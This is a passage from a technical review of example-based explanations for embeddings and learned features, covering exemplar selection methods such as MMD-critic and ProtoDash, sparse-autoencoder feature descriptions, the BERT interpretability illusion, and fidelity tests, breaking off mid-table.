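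A complete cover can also be too long to read, since every stray input must have an exemplar nearby. In another version of the program, the user sets a maximum number of exemplars, and the greedy search tries to explain as many inputs as possible. It always explains at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the most that any selection of that size could explain. With three exemplars at ε = 1, the search still explains seven of the eight sevens, even from the unlucky start at 2. The program can list the unexplained inputs, which may be anomalies.

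When the number of exemplars is limited, the search favours common variants, because explaining them adds the most inputs to the total. But in either version, an exemplar that explains 900 members looks the same as one that explains only itself, so a display should show how many members each exemplar explains. Choosing ε is also difficult. Davidson and colleagues leave it to a domain expert, but distances in an embedding space have no familiar unit. In their experiment with faces, they tuned ε to make the clusters as stable as possible.

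### What the face experiment measured

That experiment used 40 photographs each of Gerhard Schröder, Jacques Chirac and Tony Blair. A network called FaceNet computed embeddings of the faces. Davidson and colleagues clustered half of the photographs, named each cluster after the man who appeared in it most often, and kept the other 60 for testing. A nearest-neighbour program, standing in for a human viewer, then assigned a name to each test photograph by comparing it with whatever the display contained. The researchers repeated this with five different splits.

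| What the program could see | Accuracy | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 48.33% | 145 |
| A random 20% of each cluster | 44.66% | 134 |
| Cluster centres | 44.00% | 132 |
| All members | 42.00% | 126 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that exemplars are more useful than the alternatives, and suggest that their diversity may be the reason. But exemplars led random members by only 11 decisions in 300, or 3.67 percentage points. If the decisions were independent, two equally good displays could easily differ by about 4 points by chance. The decisions are not fully independent, because five test sets of 60 drawn from 120 photographs must overlap.

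The bottom row is stranger, because showing all of a cluster's members represents it most completely and should rank at or near the top in a test of how well a display conveys the cluster. It came last because the test scored the program on identifying the man. If a cluster mixes up two men, an accurate display of it will lead to wrong names. FaceNet is meant to tell people apart, and guessing would get 100 of the 300 right, so scores of 126 to 145 suggest that the clusters were badly mixed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether exemplars reveal how the model groups faces, which needs a separate test of fidelity.

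In a test on text, Davidson and colleagues embedded every sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, clustered the sentences, and joined the exemplars into a summary. They scored it by how many words it shared with four summaries written by people. With a fixed number of exemplars, the average score was 32.0, compared with 28.1 for an established method that ranks sentences by importance and 24.1 for random sentences. The human summaries scored 32.8 against one another. This is better evidence that a cover picks up a wide range of content, because the lead over random selection is large and holds for all four summaries. However, a summary can share many words with the human ones without being coherent. The sample summary opens with Aunt Petunia answering the telephone and ends with a rule of Quidditch, and someone who hasn't read the book could not reconstruct the plot from it.

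They also clustered 10,000 MNIST digits. The centre of the cluster for 7 had no crossbar, but the exemplars included crossed sevens, which is the kind of variation a cover should show. However, they clustered the digits on a t-SNE map, so ε measured distance on that map, and t-SNE distorts larger distances.

### Matching the group's distribution

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, want the representatives to reflect where members are common and where they are rare. They call the representatives prototypes, but each one is an actual input. Their method, MMD-critic, measures similarity with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is largest when x and y are identical. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

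The method compares the n members x₁ to xₙ with the m representatives z₁ to zₘ by a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

- MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A lower value means a better match. The first term depends only on the group, so the choice of representatives doesn't affect it. The middle term lowers the total when the representatives resemble many members, and the last term raises it when the representatives resemble one another.

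The MMD formula is closely related to the exemplar account of categories, in which people judge an item by adding up its similarities to all the stored members. MMD compares the average of those similarities with the average over the representatives alone. When MMD is small, someone who judged new items by their similarity to the representatives would reach nearly the same judgments as someone who remembered the whole group.

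MMD-critic selects greedily, each time adding the input that lowers MMD² most. For the eight sevens, with k(x, y) = exp(−d²/4), it first picks 2, which has the highest average similarity to the group, and then 11. MMD² is 0.501 with 2 alone and 0.093 with both.

The width of the kernel affects which representatives are chosen. A very wide kernel makes MMD² depend almost entirely on the difference between the group's average and the representatives' average. It would rank the pair 1 and 10 above 2 and 11, because the average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, which is closer to the group's average of 5.375. A very narrow kernel treats all inputs as unrelated, so every selection of the same size scores about the same.

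That second extreme matters for the method's theoretical guarantee. If adding a representative never makes the score worse, and each addition helps less the more there are already, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. In slides on the paper, also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) lists conditions meant to ensure this. One is that the similarity between any two different inputs must be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of an input's similarity to itself, where n is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that limit is about one billionth, so the kernel would have to be too narrow to tell a good representative from a bad one.

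Even under those conditions, the guarantee fails when the first representative is added. With so narrow a kernel, MMD² is about 1/n for an empty selection and 1 − 1/n for a single representative, so the match gets worse. It also gets worse for the sevens with the wider kernel, where an empty selection scores 0.324 and the seven at 2 alone scores 0.501. The greedy search can still find sensible representatives, as it does here, but the 63% figure is not a reason to trust them.

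Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested their method, MMD-critic, on handwritten digits from the USPS collection, classifying each test image by the digit of its most similar representative. MMD-critic did about as well as k-medoids or better, especially with few representatives. The test shows that the method summarises data well, but it used raw pixels and did not involve a learned embedding.

### Showing what the selection misses

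A few typical examples encourage people to overgeneralise. Someone who sees only plain sevens may conclude that the category excludes crossed ones. MMD-critic therefore adds criticisms, which are inputs that the representatives represent badly. It finds them with the witness function:

- f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity of x to the whole group minus its average similarity to the representatives. If the value is positive, the selection underrepresents the region around x; if it is negative, the selection overrepresents that region. The table gives the values for the sevens when the display shows 2 and 11.

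| Position | Average similarity to the group | Average similarity to 2 and 11 | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.284 | 0.184 | +0.100 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.379 | 0.389 | −0.011 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.500 | −0.088 |
| 10 and 12 | 0.268 | 0.389 | −0.121 |
| 11 | 0.320 | 0.500 | −0.180 |

Which inputs count as criticisms depends on whether the sign of f matters. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) defines them as the inputs with the largest values of f, which are 0 and 4, at the outer edges of the plain sevens. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo use the absolute value, which ranks 10 and 12 higher. Both are right beside a representative, and they score highly because crossed sevens make up three eighths of the group but half of the display. That is a fault in the display, but a viewer who sees another crossed seven labelled as a criticism will probably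 conclude that the display has too few of them. For an explanation, it is better to use only positive values or to label the two kinds of criticism separately.

To keep the criticisms varied, MMD-critic adds a diversity term, log det K, where K is the matrix of similarities among the chosen criticisms. The term falls as the criticisms become more alike. If allowed two criticisms of the sevens, MMD-critic picks either 10 or 12 and either 0 or 4.

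The witness function may be unreliable for large embeddings. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) warns that the function's usual estimate works poorly in high dimensions, and cites Lloyd and Ghahramani's recommendation to reduce the number of dimensions first. But the criticisms then describe the reduced space, which may have lost a distinction that the encoder makes.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used embeddings of 2,048 numbers for photographs of animals. For two breeds of dog, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. They then ran a small pilot study with the same data. Each question showed six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participant had to assign a new photograph to one of them. The three displays of selected images contained equal numbers of photographs, and a fourth showed a much larger unselected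 set. Jitkrittum's slides reproduce the results:

| Display | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Representatives only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Random members | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| Large unselected set | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the representatives. But the paper reports only four participants, all men, and a slide from Kim's talk gives three. The 12.5-point gap between the top two displays is weak evidence that criticisms help, given standard deviations of 20 and 41 points. Representatives outscored random members by a larger margin, 20 points, but that result comes from the same few people.

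One reviewer of the paper published at the NIPS conference in 2016 pointed out that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, and another that the paper didn't compare its criticisms with any existing method for finding outliers. The groups in the pilot were also named kinds of animal, and the embeddings came from a network trained with labels, so the pilot does not show whether criticisms help people understand a category that nobody has named.

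### Giving the representatives weights

MMD-critic gives every representative an equal share, which is why it overstated the crossed sevens. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the shares differ. If μⱼ is the average similarity of candidate j to the group and K holds the similarities among the candidates, their method chooses a few candidates and weights w, none of them negative, to

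- maximise wᵀμ − ½ wᵀKw.

For 2 and 11, this gives weights of 0.412 and 0.320, or 56% and 44% of the total. The true proportions are 62.5% and 37.5%, so these weights are closer than equal shares would be. The plain sevens are more spread out, so a single representative resembles them less well on average and gets less weight than their share of the group. A viewer will naturally read a weight as the proportion of the group that an example stands for, so a display should give the actual proportions too.

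To add a representative, ProtoDash picks the candidate with the largest value of μ − Kw, then recalculates all the weights. This quantity is the witness function with the learned weights in place of equal shares, so the strongest criticism of a weighted display is also the input ProtoDash would add next. With the new weights, μ − Kw is 0.132 at 0 and 4, 0.058 at 1 and 3, and 0.019 at 10 and 12. The crossed sevens no longer stand out, and the next representative comes from the edge of the plain ones.

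ProtoDash also has a guarantee that holds for a wide range of kernels. But its strength depends on the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of K for small sets of candidates, and near-duplicates make that ratio tiny. If the pool contains two inputs with a similarity of 0.99, as large collections of photographs nearly always do, the guarantee falls below half a percent of the best possible score. The experiments are better evidence for the method, since it performed about as well in them as a slower search that tests the full effect of adding each candidate.

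ProtoDash can also choose representatives from a different data set than the group they represent. If a developer can't release a model's training photographs, for instance, ProtoDash could look for public photographs that match their distribution in the embedding space. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with 1,500 MNIST digits as candidates and target sets in which one digit became increasingly common. When the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash picked that digit almost exclusively, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did much better with its 200 representatives than with those from MMD-critic or k-medoids. The other two methods selected representatives without using the target, so their choices could not adapt to it. K-medoids did slightly better than ProtoDash when the target was balanced.

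They also argue that their representatives of the digits 3 and 8 look better than those of MMD-critic, whose eights had broken curves. Better-looking representatives can be a disadvantage in an explanation, because if many eights in a cluster have broken curves, showing only well-formed ones hides what the model has grouped together.

*SPOT* (2021) replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the smallest total distance needed to move one distribution onto another. Each member carries an equal share of the group. If the representatives may receive any amount, the total distance is smallest when every member's share goes to its nearest representative, and k-medoids minimises this same total. For the sevens, 2 would receive five eighths of the group and 11 three eighths. These weights are true proportions, so they are easier to explain to a viewer than those of ProtoDash.

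### Learning the groups and their representatives together

All the methods so far can start from finished embeddings. The Bayesian Case Model (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) forms its own clusters. It is a probabilistic model of how the data might have arisen, and it learns together which cluster each feature of an input belongs to, which input best represents each cluster, and which features are important in that cluster. Inputs in a cluster tend to match its representative on the important features and vary freely on the others.

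For a feature with several possible values, the model gives each value v a score

- g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is important and the representative has the value v, and λ otherwise,

and draws the probabilities of the values from a Dirichlet distribution with these scores. On average, each value's probability is its share of the total score. Kim, Rudin and Shah illustrate the model with cartoon faces, using λ = 1 and c = 50. If a face can be green, orange or blue, and colour is important in a cluster whose representative is green, a face drawn from that cluster is green with an average probability of 51/53, or 96%. If colour is unimportant, each colour has an average probability of one third.

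An input can also combine features from several clusters. A film viewer's profile might take its horror films from one representative viewer and its action films from another. Gibbs sampling fits the model by starting from random assignments and repeatedly redrawing each unknown given the current values of the others. Because the representatives are chosen during fitting, the model favours clusters in which some real member is typical. With k-means, a representative is chosen only after the clusters are finished, so a cluster may have no member that represents it well.

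On a set of recipes, the model found a chili cluster, represented it with a recipe called "Generic Chili Recipe", and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as important. On handwritten digits, the important features included places without ink. For example, the empty area on the left of a 7 distinguishes it from a 9, which would have its loop there. A viewer could easily overlook that empty area if the representative digit were shown without its important features marked.

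Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the representative recipes on 24 people, who each saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. In half of the questions, they saw each cluster as the ingredients of its representative recipe. In the other half, they saw it as an equally long list of the top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard model that describes a cluster by how probable each ingredient is. People chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with the representative recipes and 71.3% of the time with the LDA lists. They took about equally long with both and expressed no clear preference, so they seem not to have noticed that the representative recipes helped them more.

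This experiment is stronger than the animal pilot or the face test. It used far more people than the pilot, and two people coded the correct answers by hand. Those answers agreed with the clusters that both models had assigned, so a participant who answered correctly had predicted the model's grouping. The reported significance is somewhat too high because the test statistic of 12.15 comes from treating all 384 answers as independent, although each participant gave 16.

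The experiment can't show which part of the method helped, though. Participants never saw which ingredients the model had marked as important, so the experiment didn't test that part of the explanation. It also didn't include a display with a medoid or a randomly chosen recipe from the same cluster. Any real recipe has ingredients that belong together, while a list of probable ingredients may mix several dishes, and that alone could explain the difference.

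The Bayesian Case Model has a basic limitation as an explanation of an existing encoder, because it groups the inputs itself and its groups may not match the encoder's. Someone could adapt it to continuous numbers and run it on the embeddings instead of the original features. But then the important features would be coordinates such as the 212th number of the embedding, which mean nothing to a viewer.

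### Choosing a method

If there is room for only one example per cluster, the medoid is the sensible choice. With room for several, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. In a collection of medical scans, overlooking a rare variant could be serious, so the analyst should cover every member and report ε. If that takes too many exemplars, limiting their number will tend to leave out the rare variants, so someone should also look through the members left unexplained. If viewers need to know what is common, k-medoids is the easiest method to explain, and the number of members nearest to each representative shows how much of the cluster it represents. MMD-critic or ProtoDash is worth the extra step of choosing a kernel when the analyst also wants criticisms, or when the examples must come from another data set. The Bayesian Case Model makes sense only when the analyst can still choose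 the clustering model and the inputs have features that people can read.

A random sample of the same size is worth showing next to the selection, whichever method the analyst uses. In the face test, random members came within 11 decisions of the exemplars. The recipe experiment did not include random members, and the animal pilot was too small to show whether selected examples work better than random ones. A random sample also helps the viewer notice when a selection looks tidier than its cluster.

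## Explaining a learned feature by the inputs that activate it most

Whereas a cluster has definite members, inputs belong to a feature's category to varying degrees. Researchers therefore usually explain a feature by ranking inputs by the feature's value, called its activation, and showing the top few. Most recent work of this kind is on language models and uses features from sparse autoencoders.

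### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, but many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the model represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to represent each feature with a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those combinations.

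A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer's activity is a list of numbers, x. The sparse autoencoder computes an activation for each feature i and then rebuilds x from the activations:

- fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ)
- x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training uses no labels. It adjusts the weights wᵢ, the offsets aᵢ and b, and the unit-length directions dᵢ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x). The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activation, which keeps most features at zero for most tokens.

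The penalty helps determine which categories emerge. Suppose b is zero and many tokens produce the activity (4, 3). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it with activations of 4 and 3, a total of 7. A single feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) needs an activation of only 5. If the pattern is common enough, the autoencoder lowers its total loss by devoting a feature to it, and the tokens that produce the pattern become a category.

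Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a set of 4,096 features. One of them activates on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5, so how purely Arabic the category is depends on the threshold used to define it. The category also leaves out some Arabic script, because the feature often stays at zero on the prefix "al-", where another feature is active instead.

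A feature can also depend on the training run that produced it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which one direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activity. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features found in both runs rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Before presenting a feature as one of the model's own categories, an analyst should check that it also appears in a second run.

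### From a ranking to a description

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Rank the passages by their strongest activation.
3. Take the top ten or twenty and highlight the active tokens.
4. Have a person or a language model write a short description of what they share.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 for the last step. They studied neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, because sparse autoencoders were not yet in common use. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they ran 50,000 passages through the model and wrote each description from the top 20. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between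 the predicted and true activations. OpenAI's summary reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of these, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

Descriptions have since become cheap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimated that describing a million features with an openly available model would cost $200. Some researchers still rely on the highest-ranked inputs. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4o the top passages for 100 features and asks it to describe each feature and grade how interpretable it is. The procedure also works for images. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the top images for one feature all shared a concept and those for another did not. An obvious pattern can also be misleading, which is harder to notice than the lack of any pattern.

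### What the top of the ranking leaves out

If a feature is active on 10,000 of a million tokens, the top twenty examples show only 0.2% of its activations, and these are not typical of the rest. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Someone who saw only the top examples would think the category is much narrower than it is.

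Suppose that feature is active on 1,000 tokens about nuclear weapons, with activations from 3 to 8, and on 9,000 tokens about other conflicts, with activations from 1 to 4. If at least twenty of the nuclear tokens exceed 4, the top twenty examples will all be about nuclear weapons, even though 90% of the category is about other conflicts.

One defence of top examples is that strong activations matter more. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They think something similar holds in larger models, but have only heuristic arguments for it. Even if they are right, weak activations can add up to more than strong ones when there are many more of them. If the average activations in the example are 5 for nuclear weapons and 2 for other conflicts, the totals are 5,000 and 18,000, so 78% of the feature's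 total activation comes from inputs that the top list leaves out. Most of the Arabic feature's total does come from Arabic script, so a top list would do little harm there, but readers can't tell from the list alone which kind of feature they have.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The top examples also depend on the collection of text they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this for neuron 221 in BERT, a language model that learns from unlabelled text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were statements that began with a date and described an event, and among sentences from novels, they described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Any of these lists would have looked like a good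 explanation of the neuron on its own.

To see whether this was typical, they embedded 624,712 sentences from four collections (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels). BERT represents each sentence by 768 numbers in its final layer, and they treated each number as a neuron. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the ten that most activated a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), and some contained ten random sentences.

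| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The most damaging result is that random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a coherent list is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. That average may come from only a few neurons, since the table covers just 25 sets of neuron sentences, but the examples show clearly enough that a neuron's apparent meaning can change between collections.

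Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, the collections occupy different regions of the embedding space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything. The viewer then mistakes a list of neighbours for the definition of a feature. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 in 25 sets.

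Outliers accounted for only part of the problem. The most remote 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the places in that collection's top-ten lists, yet the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most remote 10%.

BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost none in all four. Most of the trends visible in one collection, however, disappear in another.

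This experiment didn't include sparse autoencoders. The second problem should affect their features less, because they are zero on most inputs, while a BERT neuron gives every sentence some value and so always has a top ten. But their top examples still depend on the collection. Paulo and colleagues found that, in an autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never activated in 10 million tokens of one web collection. In a collection closer to the model's training data, only 1% never activated. If a feature barely activates in one collection, its examples there may show only part of its category, so the examples should come from several collections.

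### Sampling across the whole range of activations

When a feature's top ten examples are misleading, the obvious remedy is to show examples with weaker activations as well. These can be sampled in more than one way. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Paulo and colleagues divided the activations into deciles, ten groups with equal numbers of examples.

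Sampling examples by decile and sampling them from equal intervals of activation strength can give very different displays. Suppose a feature has 10,000 activations that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The strongest will be around 9 or 10, but only about 1% will exceed half the maximum. If an analyst takes four examples from each decile, most likely none of the 40 will come from the upper half of the range. With equal intervals, about half of them will. An analyst can therefore use deciles to see which inputs commonly activate the feature, and equal intervals to see how its meaning changes with strength.

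The evidence favours describing a feature from examples across its whole activation range, rather than only from those that activate it most. Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe more than 500 features from different selections of examples. They tested each description on 100 active passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 inactive ones. Descriptions written from top examples were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the active ones. Accuracy fell towards the weaker deciles for every kind of description, and it fell fastest for those written from top examples. However, some descriptions written from the whole range were too broad to be useful.

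Some of that decline is due to the features themselves, because weak activations are harder to understand even without a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people four passages from the same decile of a feature's activations and one passage on which the feature was inactive, and asked them to find the intruder. Over 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time with the strongest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20% higher with the strongest decile than with the weakest. The participants were the researchers and the model was small, so the figures may not carry over to other people and models. Still, they show that people can often recognise a feature's category from examples without a written description.

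In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, a language model could only guess which passage was the odd one out. When one passage came from the weakest decile and four from the strongest, the model identified the odd one 51% of the time. With one strong passage among four weak ones, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because strong examples resemble one another while weak ones vary, so a strong example among weak ones looks like the most typical of the five.

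That asymmetry is a reason to show strong, middling and weak activations in separate rows instead of one mixed list, and to label each row with its share of the feature's activations. The viewer can then see a narrow core and a vaguer surrounding category without having to find one phrase for both.

### Near-misses

Examples that activate a feature can't show on their own where its category ends. EleutherAI, a research group, illustrates this with a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

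Whether a test catches these mistakes depends on which inactive passages it uses. Suppose a collection contains "stop" 1,000 times: 60 after "don't", 40 after "won't", and 900 elsewhere. The table gives the accuracy of each description when half of the test passages are active. The inactive half is either random passages, which almost never contain "stop", or near-misses, which always do.

| Description | With random inactive passages | With near-misses |
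|---|---|---|
| "stop" | about 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

When descriptions are tested on random passages, the broad one does as well as the correct one and better than the narrow one. Testing on near-misses shows that the broad description is too broad. Near-misses also help a viewer, who learns more from seeing that "please stop here" has an activation of zero than from another example of "don't stop". One way to find near-misses is to look for inputs that activate a similar feature but not this one.

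Common tests use few weakly activating passages or none. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives a language model the description and asks which of 14 passages activate the feature: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) adds that a passage counts as active if its activation exceeds 1% of the maximum. If the ten random passages are all inactive, marking every passage inactive scores 71%, and a description that fits only the two strongest scores 86%. The benchmark therefore hardly penalises a description for missing weak activations.

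In a newer kind of test, used in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads a description and writes five passages that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have a higher average activation. This catches descriptions that are simply wrong, but it can miss ones that are too broad. If a feature activates only on "don't stop", the description "stop" would still pass if just one of the first five passages happened to contain "don't stop".

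### How far to trust a description's score

Researchers now also commonly score descriptions by detection and fuzzing, which take less compute than simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it checks whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. When Paulo and colleagues compared all three scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions, fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

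Later work makes fuzzing look much less dependable. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In 91.3% of the active passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the program had cut each passage around it. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the description reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule scored 0.880 under a different assumption about the inactive passages. Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut, though few test items could have revealed it. The finding shows that a high score on these items doesn't require a good description, but it doesn't show that the descriptions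 are bad.

Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the description. A second control is to shuffle the descriptions among features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one model's simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions carried information about when the features activate.

Scores for single features are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring with different texts, random draws of examples, description-writing models and wordings. For simulation scores on one small language model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The average score over many features barely changed, but the ranking of features was unstable. With simulation and detection, the ten best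 features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. A feature that scores well on one draw may have done so by chance, so it's worth scoring it again with new examples.

A high score doesn't show that the description is true of the whole category. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons as claims that a neuron activates on all inputs about a concept and on no others. By that standard, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

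A description may score badly because it misses a word ending or topic that the inputs share, and someone can then rewrite it. But if the feature activates on inputs with nothing in common, no description will help. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people distinguish these cases. Autoencoders now typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to read through, so the tool has experts judge a small number and trains a classifier to extend their judgments to the rest. The experts compare several independent descriptions with the examples, because when one language model writes a description and another grades it, both may make the same mistake.

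Some features are better explained by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern in common. Its top examples would look unrelated, but its role is clear from the text the model generates when someone turns the feature up.

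## Testing whether the examples reflect what the model learned

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it has fidelity if it predicts how the model groups inputs. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a photograph of a deer also show deer. The list is plausible, and it shows that the embedding is consistent with the label "deer" around that photograph. But the encoder may have grouped the photographs because they all show woodland.

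### Predicting the groups of hidden inputs

The most direct test of fidelity is to hide some inputs and see whether the examples are enough to predict the model's groups:

1. Set some inputs aside before choosing any examples.
2. Choose examples of each group from the remaining inputs.
3. Show people the examples and ask them to assign each hidden input to a group.
4. Count how often their answers match the model's groups, ignoring human labels.
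5. Repeat the test with random members of each group, and then with each group's average, in place of the chosen examples.

Davidson and colleagues' face test was similar, but it scored names instead of clusters.

A program can replace the people, but what the test measures then depends on how the program compares inputs. If it uses the encoder's own embeddings, the test measures only how much of the embeddings' geometry the examples preserve, and the group average scores 100% on k-means clusters by definition. Testing whether a viewer could work out the groups requires people, or a program that compares inputs without using the encoder.

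In a hypothetical example, an encoder has sorted 1,000 photographs of deer and horses into two clusters, mostly by background colour. An analyst hides 100 photographs from each cluster and tests three displays.

| What people saw for each cluster | Answers that matched the model (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples chosen by k-medoids | 150 | 75% |
| Five random members | 146 | 73% |
| One image averaged from all members | 172 | 86% |

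Guessing would score about 50%, so all three displays conveyed something about the clusters. The chosen examples were not clearly better than random ones, since a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. The averaged image did best because averaging blurs the animals and leaves the background colour. If the analyst had instead checked whether neighbours show the same animal, the score would have been close to 50%, making a fairly informative display look like a failure.

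The analyst should then repeat the test with other example pools, other numbers of examples, and encoders trained from other random seeds. A retrained encoder may form different clusters, which is worth measuring separately. The numbers assigned to clusters are arbitrary, so the comparison has to count the pairs of photographs that both encoders group together or both separate. With two clusters, encoders that agree on 90% of the photographs treat about 82% of pairs the same way (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for unrelated clusters of equal size. When this figure is low, the examples describe one training run and may not apply to the next.

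The last control is an encoder with the same architecture and random weights. Suppose people can predict its clusters 72% of the time. Their 75% accuracy on the trained encoder is still evidence of fidelity, but not evidence that the examples show anything the encoder learned. Overall colour can affect the output of an untrained network too, and the examples may convey little besides colour.

### Comparing a trained model with an untrained one

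Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested 14 ways of finding the training example most similar to an input, using classifiers trained on six datasets of images, text and tables. In their randomisation test, they ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means that the similarity measure does not depend on what the model learned, so they looked for correlations near zero.

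They regard this as a minimal test of faithfulness, while their other two tests concern plausibility. In the identical-class test, the most similar training example must have the label that the model predicts. For the identical-subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, so that cats and aeroplanes might both belong to class A. After they trained the model on the merged labels, the training example most similar to a cat still had to be a cat. According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), a random choice passes either test 1/C of the time if there are C equally common original classes.

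| Measure of similarity | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
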